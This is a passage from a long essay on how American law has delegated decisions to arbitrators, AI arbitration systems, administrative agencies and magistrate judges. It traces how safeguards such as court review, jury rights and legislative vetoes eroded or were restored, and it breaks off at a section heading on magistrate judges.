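Justices Stevens and Souter replied with a historical argument. In 1925, lawyers thought that Congress's power over interstate commerce reached few workers other than those who moved goods across state lines, so exempting workers "engaged in" interstate commerce exempted nearly every worker Congress thought it could cover. Courts later accepted a much wider power over commerce. The Supreme Court read section 2 more broadly to match, which brought ordinary jobs in shops and offices under the Act, but it did not broaden the exemption in the same way. Piatt's assurance to the Senate still protected seamen and truck drivers, but most other employees lost that protection without any vote in Congress.

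The Court has since read what remains of the exemption fairly generously. It held in 2019 that truck drivers whom a company calls independent contractors can rely on it, and in 2022 that airline staff who load cargo can do so too.

### No wider review, and no joining together

In Hall Street v. Mattel (2008), a landlord and a toy company disputed who should pay to clean up a polluted site. They had agreed that a court could overturn the award if the arbitrator got the law wrong. The Supreme Court refused to enforce that part of the agreement. Justice Souter wrote that section 10 and the section on correcting awards list the only grounds available under the Act, and that wider review would turn arbitration into the first stage of a lawsuit. In 1922 the English Court of Appeal had refused to let sugar traders give up review on questions of law. American parties could no longer obtain such review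 under the federal Act even if both sides agreed to it, although the Court left open whether they could get it under state law.

Hall Street also left courts little room, at least in purely domestic cases, for the second look at awards that the Supreme Court had promised in Mitsubishi. Lower courts still disagree about whether they may overturn an award because an arbitrator knowingly ignored the law.

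Three later decisions concerned class actions, in which one person sues for many who have the same complaint. Companies had begun to write clauses that required each customer or employee to arbitrate alone. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax they were charged on a phone advertised as free. California's courts treated a ban on class actions as unfair, and so unenforceable, in standard-form consumer contracts where the sums were small. Justice Scalia, for a majority of five, held that the federal Act overrode this rule because class proceedings make arbitration slower and more formal. The dissenters thought the rule was an ordinary contract defence of the kind section 2 preserves. AT&T's clause was unusually generous, since a customer who won more than the company's last offer would receive at least $7,500, but the decision also protected less generous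 clauses.

American Express v. Italian Colors (2013) weakened the other reassurance in Mitsubishi, that arbitration would leave statutory rights intact. A restaurant and other small businesses accused American Express of breaking antitrust law. The expert evidence needed to prove it would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, but none of them could individually recover more than $38,549. The Court upheld the arbitration clause's ban on class proceedings. Justice Scalia wrote that a party still has the right to pursue a claim that costs more to prove than it is worth. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the clause let American Express insulate itself from antitrust liability.

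In Epic Systems v. Lewis (2018), employees relied on a 1935 federal labour law that protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection". Justice Gorsuch, writing for another five-justice majority, held that the law covers organising and collective bargaining but does not give workers a right to class procedures in court or arbitration. Employers could therefore require workers to bring wage claims individually.

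### How many people this covers

Alexander Colvin, a labour relations scholar at Cornell University, surveyed private-sector workplaces without unions in 2017. Of the 627 that took part, all with at least 50 employees, 53.9% required their staff to arbitrate legal disputes. Those workplaces employed 56.2% of the workers in the survey, from which Colvin estimated that about 60 million workers nationally were subject to such a requirement. In 1992, the year after Gilmer, the comparable share was about 2%. The national estimate may be somewhat high, because Colvin applied the survey figure to smaller workplaces he had not surveyed, and the clauses were more common in large companies.

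In 2019 the Economic Policy Institute, which had published Colvin's survey, and the Center for Popular Democracy projected that by 2024 over 80% of nonunion private-sector workers would have to arbitrate individually, a larger share than Colvin had estimated. *Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton 2024) still used Colvin's estimate. For consumers, it cites a 2019 count by the law professor Imre Szalai, who found arbitration clauses in the consumer contracts of 81 of the 100 largest American companies.

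### Do people do worse in arbitration?

Supporters of these clauses argue that most people with a small claim cannot afford to go to court. Few lawyers will take a wage dispute worth a few thousand dollars, and a lawsuit can last for years. Arbitration has simpler procedures, less exchange of documents and almost no appeals. The law professor Samuel Estreicher compared arbitration to a Saturn, a cheap and reliable car, and the courts to a system that gives a few people Cadillacs and everyone else rickshaws. An employer that pays the arbitrator's fee also removes a cost that the employee might otherwise face.

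Figures on speed support this, but figures on results are less encouraging. In an earlier study, Colvin examined employment cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007. Cases that ended in an award took about a year, roughly half as long as a federal case took to reach trial. Employees won 21.4% of them, and the median award was $36,500. In federal employment discrimination trials, employees had won about 36% of the time, and the median award was roughly $176,000.

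However, the cases that arbitrators hear differ from those that go to trial. Judges throw out many weak claims before trial, whereas arbitrators more often hear them, and lawyers tend to take the stronger and more valuable cases to court. Eisenberg and Hill's 2003 comparison found no significant difference between arbitration and court for higher-paid employees whose claims did not involve discrimination. Colvin also found that employees did worse against employers that arbitrated often. Those employers might have won arbitrators' favour, as critics suspect, or they might have better lawyers and settle their bad cases earlier.

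All these figures leave out people who never file. A 2015 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, examined arbitration over several financial products, including credit cards and payday loans. It found only about 25 cases a year in which consumers claimed $1,000 or less. Cynthia Estlund, a labour law scholar, estimated in 2018 that arbitration clauses deter workers from bringing hundreds of thousands of employment claims a year. Such estimates depend heavily on how many people would otherwise have sued. But if even a small part of the estimate is right, the ban on joining claims together harms claimants more than any difference in how arbitrators and juries decide.

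Since about 2019, lawyers have made it expensive for companies to require individual arbitration by filing thousands of separate claims at once, a tactic called mass arbitration. The company owes a fee on each claim. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of its couriers, which meant more than $9 million in fees. He noted that DoorDash had written the clause it now wanted to avoid.

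### Car dealers and harassment claimants

Congress has restored the right to go to court for a few groups, including car dealers in 2002. Manufacturers had put arbitration clauses into the franchise agreements that dealers needed to stay in business, and after Southland the state laws that protected dealers could not keep those disputes in court. Under the new statute, a manufacturer and a dealer can arbitrate only if both consent in writing after the dispute has arisen, and the arbitrator must give the factual and legal reasons for the award.

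Congress later protected other groups. The Military Lending Act of 2006 barred arbitration clauses in covered consumer loans to service members, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred them in residential mortgages and for certain whistleblower claims.

Congress passed the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act in 2022, after large numbers of women in the #MeToo movement had publicly described sexual harassment at work. Gretchen Carlson, a television presenter who had sued the head of Fox News, campaigned against arbitration clauses because they kept such complaints private. The House passed the Act by 335 votes to 97, and the Senate passed it without a recorded vote. Under the Act, a person who brings a sexual assault or harassment claim can disregard an arbitration clause or a ban on class actions that they signed before the dispute. In effect, Congress gave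 back to these claimants alone the right to withdraw from arbitration that the 1925 Act had removed.

Broader attempts to restrict arbitration failed. In July 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau banned clauses that blocked class actions over financial products, but Congress cancelled the rule within four months, with the Vice President breaking a tie in the Senate. The House twice passed a bill to end compulsory arbitration for consumers and employees generally, first in 2019 and again in the month the harassment law took effect, but the Senate never passed it.

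The dealers fit the prediction that safeguards last longer, or come back sooner, when they benefit an organised group. Dealers operate in every congressional district and have a strong trade association, and their opponents were a handful of manufacturers. Many of these dealers also put arbitration clauses in their own customers' contracts, and the 2002 law did not affect those clauses.

People who have suffered harassment had no comparable organisation. They seem to have succeeded because their cause drew publicity and their request was narrow. Microsoft, Uber, Google and Facebook had already stopped requiring arbitration of harassment claims by the end of 2018, so the change posed fairly little threat to employers, and few politicians wanted to defend secrecy about sexual assault. Workers with wage claims, which are usually for small sums, have found it harder to get publicity.

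### Machines as arbitrators

Horton expects companies to want machine arbitrators. In his scenario, an arbitration provider licenses a program, a business names it in its standard contract, the parties submit documents, and the program uses them to produce an award. Machines already decide some cases outside the United States. A Dutch online private court has automated default judgments on unpaid loans. In 2019, a system in Hangzhou, China, resolved a lending dispute in thirty minutes under human oversight.

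Horton thinks that objections to machine judges are weaker in arbitration. A court that could not explain its decision might violate a litigant's constitutional rights, but arbitrators already issue awards in private and without reasons. Businesses often arbitrate simple debts and disputes over whether a worker is an employee, which prediction programs handle comparatively well. Automation would also sharply reduce the cost of mass arbitration. But Horton warns that companies which arbitrate constantly could learn how to win cases decided by a particular program.

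He nevertheless concludes that the federal Act does not require courts to enforce agreements for machine arbitration, because in 1925 "arbitration" meant a decision by a person. Each state could then decide whether to allow it. He considers this wiser than a national rule while nobody knows how machine arbitration would work.

Two practising lawyers read the Act as requiring a human arbitrator. In Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards*, Ted Folkman relies on dictionaries from 1910 and 1913 that define an arbitrator as a person, and on the grounds for setting aside an award. He argues that those grounds include partiality and corruption, which are human failings, and that a biased algorithm is not partial or corrupt in that sense. He avoids the question of whether machines can reason. David Evans, writing in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence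 & Law (2026), uses similar evidence but adds a claim that is easier to dispute, that judgments about fairness or good faith need a moral agent.

Szalai disagrees with both. Evans reports him as arguing that the merchants behind the Act wanted parties to be free to choose an efficient way of settling disputes, and that a program can be one. Evans replies that if parties cannot add a ground of review to the Act, as Hall Street held, they cannot change its meaning of "arbitrator" either. They may agree to settle a dispute by flipping a coin, but they cannot ask a court to confirm the result as an award. Hall Street, which took a safeguard away in 2008, has thus become the main support for keeping a human arbitrator. Folkman is not sure courts will accept this argument, because they have sometimes stretched the law to favour arbitration.

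The California Senate voted in January 2026 to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Horton told Bloomberg Government that a complete ban on AI in arbitration might fail under existing Supreme Court decisions, which stop states from interfering with the basic features of arbitration, unless the Court first held that the Act excludes automation.

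### The human arbitrator's part since November 2025

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has run arbitrations since 1926, opened its "AI Arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. Its announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the program to construction disputes between two parties who both chose to use it and needed no oral hearing. The program summarises each side's claims and evidence, the parties comment on the summaries, and the program drafts an award. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

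The human arbitrator's role has grown slightly stronger in the written rules. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consented to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, with a human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" it. The *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, add that the human revises the decision as needed and issues the award. In both versions, the program picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, and the award is normally due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments.

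The range of cases has changed more. By December 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page listed the service for commercial as well as construction disputes, still limited to two-party cases decided on documents alone. The association has told Bloomberg that it expects to extend the service to consumer and employment cases eventually. At present, its rules let a party refuse the AI process after a dispute has arisen and have an ordinary arbitration instead. This is close to the protection that car dealers needed an Act of Congress to obtain, but the association can amend its own rules.

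Evans considers the arrangement lawful because the human arbitrators have relevant expertise and full authority to reject the draft. Folkman thinks it is probably lawful. Evans also lists signs that a review is only cosmetic, such as a reviewer who looks only for obvious errors, lacks the time or information to assess the draft, or is under pressure not to depart from it. Five business days may be plenty for a short file, particularly since the association says the arbitrator also checks the program's analysis of the key issues before the program drafts the award. They might not be enough for the higher-value claims the association plans to add.

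A party who suspected an arbitrator of rubber-stamping a draft award would have trouble proving it, because the parties never see the draft and agree under the rules not to call the arbitrator to testify in court. In LaPaglia v. Valve, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case, and a federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. Even a court with jurisdiction could do little about bad legal reasoning, because section 10 provides only narrow grounds for overturning an award. Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough.

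A Canadian decision reported in 2026 went further and set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* calls the decision apparently novel and asks how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without glaring errors. One way would be to compare drafts with final awards. The law firm Travers Smith has suggested that parties would want to know, in each case, whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, but its page on the service does not state how often its arbitrators change the result.

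## American administrative agencies and review by the courts

Unlike an arbitrator, whose power comes from a contract, an administrative agency gets its power from a statute. An agency is a public body, separate from the legislature and the courts, that makes rules or decides cases in a particular field. Congress created the first major federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to stop railways from charging farmers and small shippers unreasonable rates. No more than three of its five members could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

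When a railway ignored one of the Commission's orders, the Commission had to ask a federal court to enforce it. The court heard the facts again, treating the Commission's findings as initial evidence that the railway could rebut. Railways often withheld their best evidence until the case reached court. By 1905 the Supreme Court had decided sixteen cases about the Commission's orders, and the railways had won fifteen. Justice Harlan, dissenting in 1897, thought the Court was making the Commission "a useless body for all practical purposes".

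The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the Commission set maximum rates and made its orders binding unless a court suspended them, so a railway that objected to an order now had to go to court. The Act left open how closely judges should review an order. In 1910 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not overturn an order merely because they thought it unwise. By 1912 it was accepting the Commission's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supported them, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the same conclusion.

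In a 2011 article, the law professor Thomas Merrill describes this change as an improvised response to a political crisis. Shippers and reforming politicians were angry with the courts for obstructing the Commission, and the judges retreated to reviewing its decisions as an appeal court reviews those of a trial court. Nobody had measured how often the Commission got its facts right, so its record does not explain the change.

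### Crowell v. Benson: the facts that judges kept

Railway rates were a matter between companies and the government. Courts had traditionally decided what one private person owed another, so it was less clear that an agency could do so. In 1927 Congress set up a scheme to compensate dock and harbour workers for injuries, with officials called deputy commissioners to decide the claims. One of them, Letus Crowell, ordered Charles Benson to compensate a man named Knudsen. Benson said Knudsen had not been working for him when he was injured. A federal judge heard the evidence afresh and agreed with Benson.

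In Crowell v. Benson (1932), the Supreme Court divided the facts into two groups. Chief Justice Hughes held that Congress could leave ordinary facts, such as how an injury happened and how serious it was, to the agency. The agency's findings were final if evidence supported them, but courts would still decide all questions of law. Hughes compared the agency to the juries and court-appointed officials who had long found facts for judges, a comparison that later mattered for magistrate judges.

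But a judge had to decide two facts de novo: whether the accident happened on navigable waters, and whether the injured man was the defendant's employee. Congress's constitutional power to impose the scheme depended on both. Hughes reasoned that if an agency had the final say on such facts, it could extend federal power beyond its limits by getting them wrong. Justice Brandeis, one of three dissenters, found no such requirement in the Constitution and warned that retrials would defeat the scheme's purpose of providing quick compensation.

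The reservation fell out of use, though no decision overruled it. In 1940 the Court accepted a deputy commissioner's finding on whether a dead man had been a crew member, although the statute's coverage depended on the answer. In 1944 Justice Frankfurter wrote that he had supposed the doctrine to be at rest, and in 1982 four justices observed that later cases had undermined it. The reservation had mostly helped employers and their insurers, who were organised, so its disappearance is evidence against the idea that organised beneficiaries keep their safeguards. They may have cared less about losing it because they could still challenge agencies on questions of law.

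A related safeguard for individuals has lasted. In 1922 the Court held that a person facing deportation who claims to be an American citizen has a right to have a court decide that claim. Congress later wrote the right into the immigration statute, and a trial judge still decides the question if the facts are genuinely disputed.

### The intelligible principle test

Because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, the courts also inferred a limit on how much of it Congress could hand over. The usual version of the limit dates from J. W. Hampton v. United States (1928). Congress had allowed the president to raise or lower import duties by up to half to offset differences between American and foreign costs of production. Chief Justice Taft upheld the law because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow.

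The Court has struck down statutes for failing this requirement only in 1935, when it rejected two provisions of the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, with no guidance on when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" that trade groups had drafted for their own industries. In Schechter Poultry, the Court ruled unanimously for a Brooklyn poultry business prosecuted under one of these codes.

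After that the Court accepted very general principles. It upheld a power to license radio stations in the "public interest" in 1943 and a power to fix "fair and equitable" prices in 1944. In Whitman v. American Trucking (2001) it upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The law professor Cass Sunstein observed in 2000 that the Court had used the nondelegation doctrine to strike down statutes in only one of the previous 212 years.

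Five justices showed interest in a stricter test around 2019, but the Court kept the old one by six votes to three in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission sets the rate with advice from a private company, and the challengers argued that this was a tax without a limit. Justice Kagan replied that Congress had told the agency to raise a "sufficient" amount, which ruled out raising too much or too little, and had said who and what the money was for. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that the word "sufficient" hardly restrains anyone.

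This safeguard was weak from the start rather than worn away over time. The Court upheld every delegation that came before it until 1935, and its decisions that year were the exception. Since 2022 the Court has used a different device, the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of vast economic and political importance. The doctrine narrows particular delegations but does not forbid Congress to make them.

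### The Administrative Procedure Act as a bargain

New Deal agencies multiplied in the 1930s, and the American Bar Association and many businesses wanted courts to control them tightly. Congress passed a bill to do this in 1940, but President Roosevelt vetoed it. A compromise, the Administrative Procedure Act, passed in 1946 without recorded opposition. In 1950 the Supreme Court described it as a formula on which opposing political forces had "come to rest".

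Supporters of the agencies kept the broad powers that Congress had already granted. In return, an agency that wanted to make a rule generally had to publish a proposal, accept comments from the public and explain the final version. Officials who heard individual cases gained some independence from the agency's prosecutors. People harmed by a decision could usually go to court, where the strength of review depended on the question:

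- On law, the Act told the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law" and to "interpret constitutional and statutory provisions".
- On facts found at a formal hearing, the court applied the substantial evidence standard.
- On most other choices, it could intervene if the agency had been "arbitrary" or "capricious".

Lawyers have argued about the instruction on law ever since, although it looks plain. In 1944 the Court had accepted a labour agency's view that newspaper sellers were "employees" because the view had a reasonable basis in law. Some scholars think Congress meant to end this kind of deference, while others think it meant to restate the existing law, including the deference.

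Exceptions weakened the duty to consult the public. An agency can skip the proposal stage if it has "good cause", for instance in an emergency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Meanwhile, courts demanded better reasons from agencies. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not properly explained why it dropped the airbag option.

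### The legislative veto

Congress also kept a safeguard for itself. From 1932 it often delegated power on the condition that it could cancel particular uses of that power. An official reported a decision to Congress, and the decision took effect unless one house, or sometimes both, passed a resolution against it within a fixed time. The resolution did not need the president's signature. By 1983 Congress had written 295 such procedures into 196 statutes, covering matters from arms sales to consumer protection. *How Congress can claw back its oversight power* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls this legislative veto the "caveat" with which Congress gave its authority away.

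The case that ended the legislative veto involved Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya to Indian parents, who had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because leaving would cause him extreme hardship. The statute let either house of Congress overrule such a suspension. In December 1975 the House of Representatives overruled six of the roughly 340 suspensions before it, including Chadha's, without a debate or a recorded vote.

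In INS v. Chadha (1983) the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the veto was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that cancelling the suspension of Chadha's deportation was a legislative act because it changed his legal rights, and that the Constitution requires both houses to pass such an act and present it to the president. The reasoning applied to almost every legislative veto in federal law.

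The Court then had to decide whether the power to suspend deportations survived without the veto that had limited it. The majority held that it did, relying on a general clause in the immigration statute that preserved the rest of the law if a court struck out a part. Justice Rehnquist objected that Congress had never been willing to grant that power without keeping a veto. Justice White thought Congress now had to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing over power without control.

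Lower courts did sometimes strike down the delegation as well. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the president's power to delay spending because it found that Congress would never have granted that power without a veto. Under most of the affected statutes, though, the delegate kept the power and was no longer subject to the veto. The Court's ruling therefore left in place powers that Congress might not have granted without the veto it had bargained for.

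Informal vetoes survived Chadha. Louis Fisher, a specialist on Congress, counted more than 400 new ones between 1983 and the end of 2004. Most required an agency to get a committee's approval before moving money or starting a project. They have no legal force after the ruling, but agencies tend to comply because the same committees write their budgets.

### The Congressional Review Act and its 43 uses

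In 1996 Congress adopted a substitute that met the Court's objection, the Congressional Review Act. *Congress Reviewed* (2025), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, explains that agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can cancel a rule with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. The Senate does not need its usual 60 votes. The agency cannot then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the Act also bars courts from reviewing how Congress used it.

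The Act is far weaker than the old legislative veto because it requires the president's signature. Presidents rarely want to cancel rules from their own agencies, and overriding a president's refusal takes two-thirds of both houses. The Act therefore works mainly just after the presidency changes party. In one exception, Congress used it to cancel a 2017 rule on arbitration clauses in financial contracts, which came from a bureau whose director the previous president had appointed.

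Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 42 repeals up to 11 December 2025, and 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law* (27 April 2026) announces another repeal, bringing the total to at least 43.

| President | Repeals signed | Resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
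| Obama | 0 | 5 |
| Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
| Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Trump, second term | at least 23 | 0 by December 2025 |

The total could soon rise, since Newsroom America listed a resolution against a pollution rule for ships in Californian ports as Senate business on 2 December 2026. More than half of all the repeals date from 2025 and 2026, partly because Congress now treats more kinds of decisions as rules. In 2025 it cancelled permissions that let California set its own vehicle emissions standards, although its auditors and the Senate's adviser on procedure had concluded that the permissions were not rules. Brugger (2026) reports in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* that the Trump administration has submitted Biden-era decisions to Congress as rules so that Congress can overturn them. The April 2026 repeal ended a 20-year ban on new mining leases across about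 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota.

The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that this use of the Act breaks the Act's own limits and threatens decisions that people have long relied on. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, told Brugger that agencies should submit such actions to Congress so that elected members can answer for them. Members of Congress could use the legislative veto against a sitting president's officials, but they have mostly used its substitute, the Review Act, to help a new president undo a predecessor's work.

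### Chevron's two steps

A year after Chadha, the Supreme Court changed how judges applied the 1946 instruction on questions of law. In areas with dirty air, the Clean Air Act required a permit for a new or modified "stationary source" of pollution. Under President Reagan, the Environmental Protection Agency decided that a whole factory could count as one source, so its owner could replace a boiler without this permit if the factory's total emissions did not rise significantly. Environmental groups argued that each boiler was a source.

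In Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984), the Court upheld the agency's reading and described a procedure in two steps:

1. The judge asks whether Congress has directly addressed the precise question. If it has, the judge applies Congress's answer.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the judge asks whether the agency's answer is a permissible one, and accepts it even if another reading seems better.

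Justice Stevens justified the second step on the grounds that judges are not experts in air pollution and do not answer to voters, whereas an agency works under an elected president. The opinion did not discuss the Administrative Procedure Act's instruction to courts. In 2001 the Court limited the procedure mainly to cases where Congress had let the agency make binding rules or decisions. In 2005 it held that an agency could depart from a court's earlier reading of an ambiguous statute, so the law's accepted meaning could change when the president did.

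Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations in federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 77.4% of the time when judges applied Chevron and 53.6% when they did not. When judges reached Chevron's second step, agencies won almost 94% of the time.

Challengers won about 46% of disputes when courts did not apply Chevron and about 23% when they did. If deference caused the whole gap, it halved the number of errors that review could correct. But judges did not decide at random when to apply Chevron. A judge who already agreed with an agency might cite Chevron for convenience, and one who disagreed might find a reason why it did not apply. Interpretations that qualified for Chevron had also often been through public comment, which may have improved them. Agencies may have taken more legal risks when they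 expected deference, and their opponents may have brought only stronger cases, both of which would make deference look less powerful than it was. Barnett and Walker warned against attributing the whole difference to the doctrine. They searched for decisions that mentioned Chevron, so their figures leave out cases in which nobody raised it.

### Loper Bright and the return to independent judgment

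Fishing companies on the Atlantic coast brought the case that ended Chevron. A federal agency had ordered them to pay up to about $710 a day for observers who rode on their boats to check catches. The statute did not specify who should pay in their fishery. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts "may not defer" to an agency simply because a statute is ambiguous.

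Judges can still learn from an agency's reading of a statute, especially if that reading is long-standing and consistent. They must respect a statute that actually gives an agency discretion, for instance to define a term or to set "reasonable" limits. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron remain in force. The Supreme Court last deferred under Chevron in 2016, so the end of Chevron deference affected lower courts most.

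The 1946 instruction remained in the statute through forty years of deference but lost much of its effect. The Court restored it without new legislation, which shows that the erosion of a safeguard can be reversed. Well-organised business groups and conservative legal foundations had campaigned against Chevron for years, and they supplied the fishermen's lawyers.

The end of Chevron deference in 2024 has had uneven effects so far. In January 2025 an appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's "net neutrality" rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Under Chevron, courts had upheld such rules in 2016 and then, in 2019, most of the agency's decision to abandon them. The judges in 2025 chose a single reading of the statute, so the agency can no longer switch with each president. Other agencies have won without Chevron. In March 2025 the Supreme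 Court upheld a rule on gun kits by seven votes to two. Two months later it told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far an environmental study needs to go, because that choice is mostly one of fact and policy. Simple counts of agency wins before and after 2024 will have the same weakness as the earlier comparison, because agencies now write different rules and opponents bring different cases.

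In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to find and repeal rules that conflicted with ten recent Supreme Court judgments, beginning with Loper Bright. He told them to use the "good cause" exception to skip public comment where they lawfully could. Loper Bright had revived one safeguard in the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act, the courts' independent judgment on questions of law, and the order used that ruling as a reason to avoid another safeguard in the Act, public comment.

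### Jarkesy and the right to a jury

The day before Loper Bright, the Court returned another kind of decision to the courts in SEC v. Jarkesy (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, who ran two hedge funds, of misleading investors. It brought the case before its own administrative judge, as a 2010 law allowed, and ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. Six justices held that he had a constitutional right to a jury, because the charge resembled a common-law fraud claim and courts of law had traditionally imposed money penalties.

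Critics of the Commission's tribunal had long pointed to its results. *The Wall Street Journal* calculated in 2015 that the Commission had won 90% of contested cases before its own judges over about four and a half years, against 69% in federal court. That gap may be weak evidence of bias, since the Commission chose where to bring each case. In 2017, the law professor Urska Velikonja found no robust link between the forum and the outcome.

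The Court distinguished fraud from what it calls public rights, such as immigration, taxes and government benefits, which agencies can still decide without a jury. Lower courts have disagreed about penalties that lie between the two. In 2025 one appeals court threw out the Federal Communications Commission's $57 million fine against AT&T for mishandling customers' location data, while two others upheld similar fines against AT&T's competitors. Another appeals court ruled that the Department of Labor could not use its own judges to make a New Jersey farm pay more than half a million dollars in penalties and back wages over its treatment of foreign seasonal workers.

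### Trump v. Slaughter: independence removed, powers kept

The Court also considered the limit on removing commissioners, which dated from 1887. In Humphrey's Executor (1935), it had upheld the same limit for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Congress created many later agencies assuming they would have some independence from the White House.

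President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in 2025 without claiming any of the permitted causes. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three and overruled Humphrey's Executor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so officials who exercise that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them at will. The majority regarded the Commission's powers to make binding regulations, decide cases and sue in the government's name as executive. Justice Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution never mentions removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

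The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, differently because of its "distinct historical tradition". On the same day, it upheld the limit on dismissing the bank's governors. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the Federal Reserve ruling as narrow and says it faulted the administration for not letting one governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. The dissenters asked why only the agency that influences monetary policy should escape the rule. Financial markets have an interest in a central bank that presidents cannot control, but the majority relied on history instead.

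Congress had granted large powers on the condition that the people using them would be independent. As in Chadha, the Court removed the condition and left the powers in place. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, accepted that Congress might never have delegated so much without that independence. He also noted that a president would probably veto any bill to take the powers back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

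Congress has some weaker options. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or requiring a supermajority. On most commissions, a supermajority would need at least one vote from the party out of power. Those rules would also slow the agency down, or stop it altogether if the Senate refused to fill vacancies.

### Who gains when courts take decisions back

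The case for trusting agencies rests on the technical nature of the questions they answer. In her Loper Bright dissent, Justice Kagan gave the example of deciding when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under drug law. Agency scientists can explain what depends on the answer, while a judge would have to learn it from the lawyers. An agency also gives one answer for the whole country, while a dozen appeals courts may give several. In a 2018 study, Barnett, Walker and Christina Boyd found that judges' political leanings affected their decisions less when they applied Chevron. Loper Bright's defenders answer that agencies are not neutral experts on the extent of their own power, and that judges can hear expert evidence and still decide for themselves what the law means.

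They also point to people harmed by deference. Thomas Buffington, a disabled veteran, lost about three years of benefits because of a deadline in a Department of Veterans Affairs regulation. The statute contained no deadline, but a court deferred to the department. Gorsuch used the case in 2022 to argue that Chevron favoured the government over ordinary people, who cannot lobby an agency for a better rule.

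Critics object that the recent decisions weaken agencies more than they protect people like Buffington. Veterans benefit from Loper Bright when they dispute the meaning of a statute. But people whom an agency refuses a pension or orders to leave the country get no jury under Jarkesy, because the Court classes those matters as public rights. In March 2026 the Court unanimously told judges to defer to immigration officials on whether the undisputed facts of an asylum claim amount to persecution. The farm that escaped the Department of Labor's order was the employer, and part of the money at stake was its workers' wages.

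For most individuals, the older, deferential review of facts still matters more than Loper Bright or Jarkesy. Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus, in a 2016 report for a federal advisory body, found that judges sent back about 45% of the disability benefit decisions that claimants challenged, mostly because officials had explained the refusal badly or overlooked medical evidence. Only a small fraction of refused claimants reach a federal court, and neither ruling makes it easier for the rest to get there.

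## Magistrate judges and the consent of the parties

American federal courts also delegate decisions to their own officials. Magistrate judges settle disputes over evidence, advise on motions and, if all parties agree, handle a civil case through to judgment. District judges, the ordinary federal trial judges, appoint them for renewable eight-year terms.

District judges have much stronger protection. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and they keep their posts for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. Congress also cannot cut their pay. Article III of the Constitution provides this security so that judges can rule against the government without fearing for their jobs. It also gives the judicial power of the United States to courts made up of such judges, so it was doubtful whether Congress could let an untenured official decide a lawsuit. Congress's solution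 was to let such an official decide a case only if the parties agreed to give up a tenured judge.

### The conditions of 1968, 1976 and 1979

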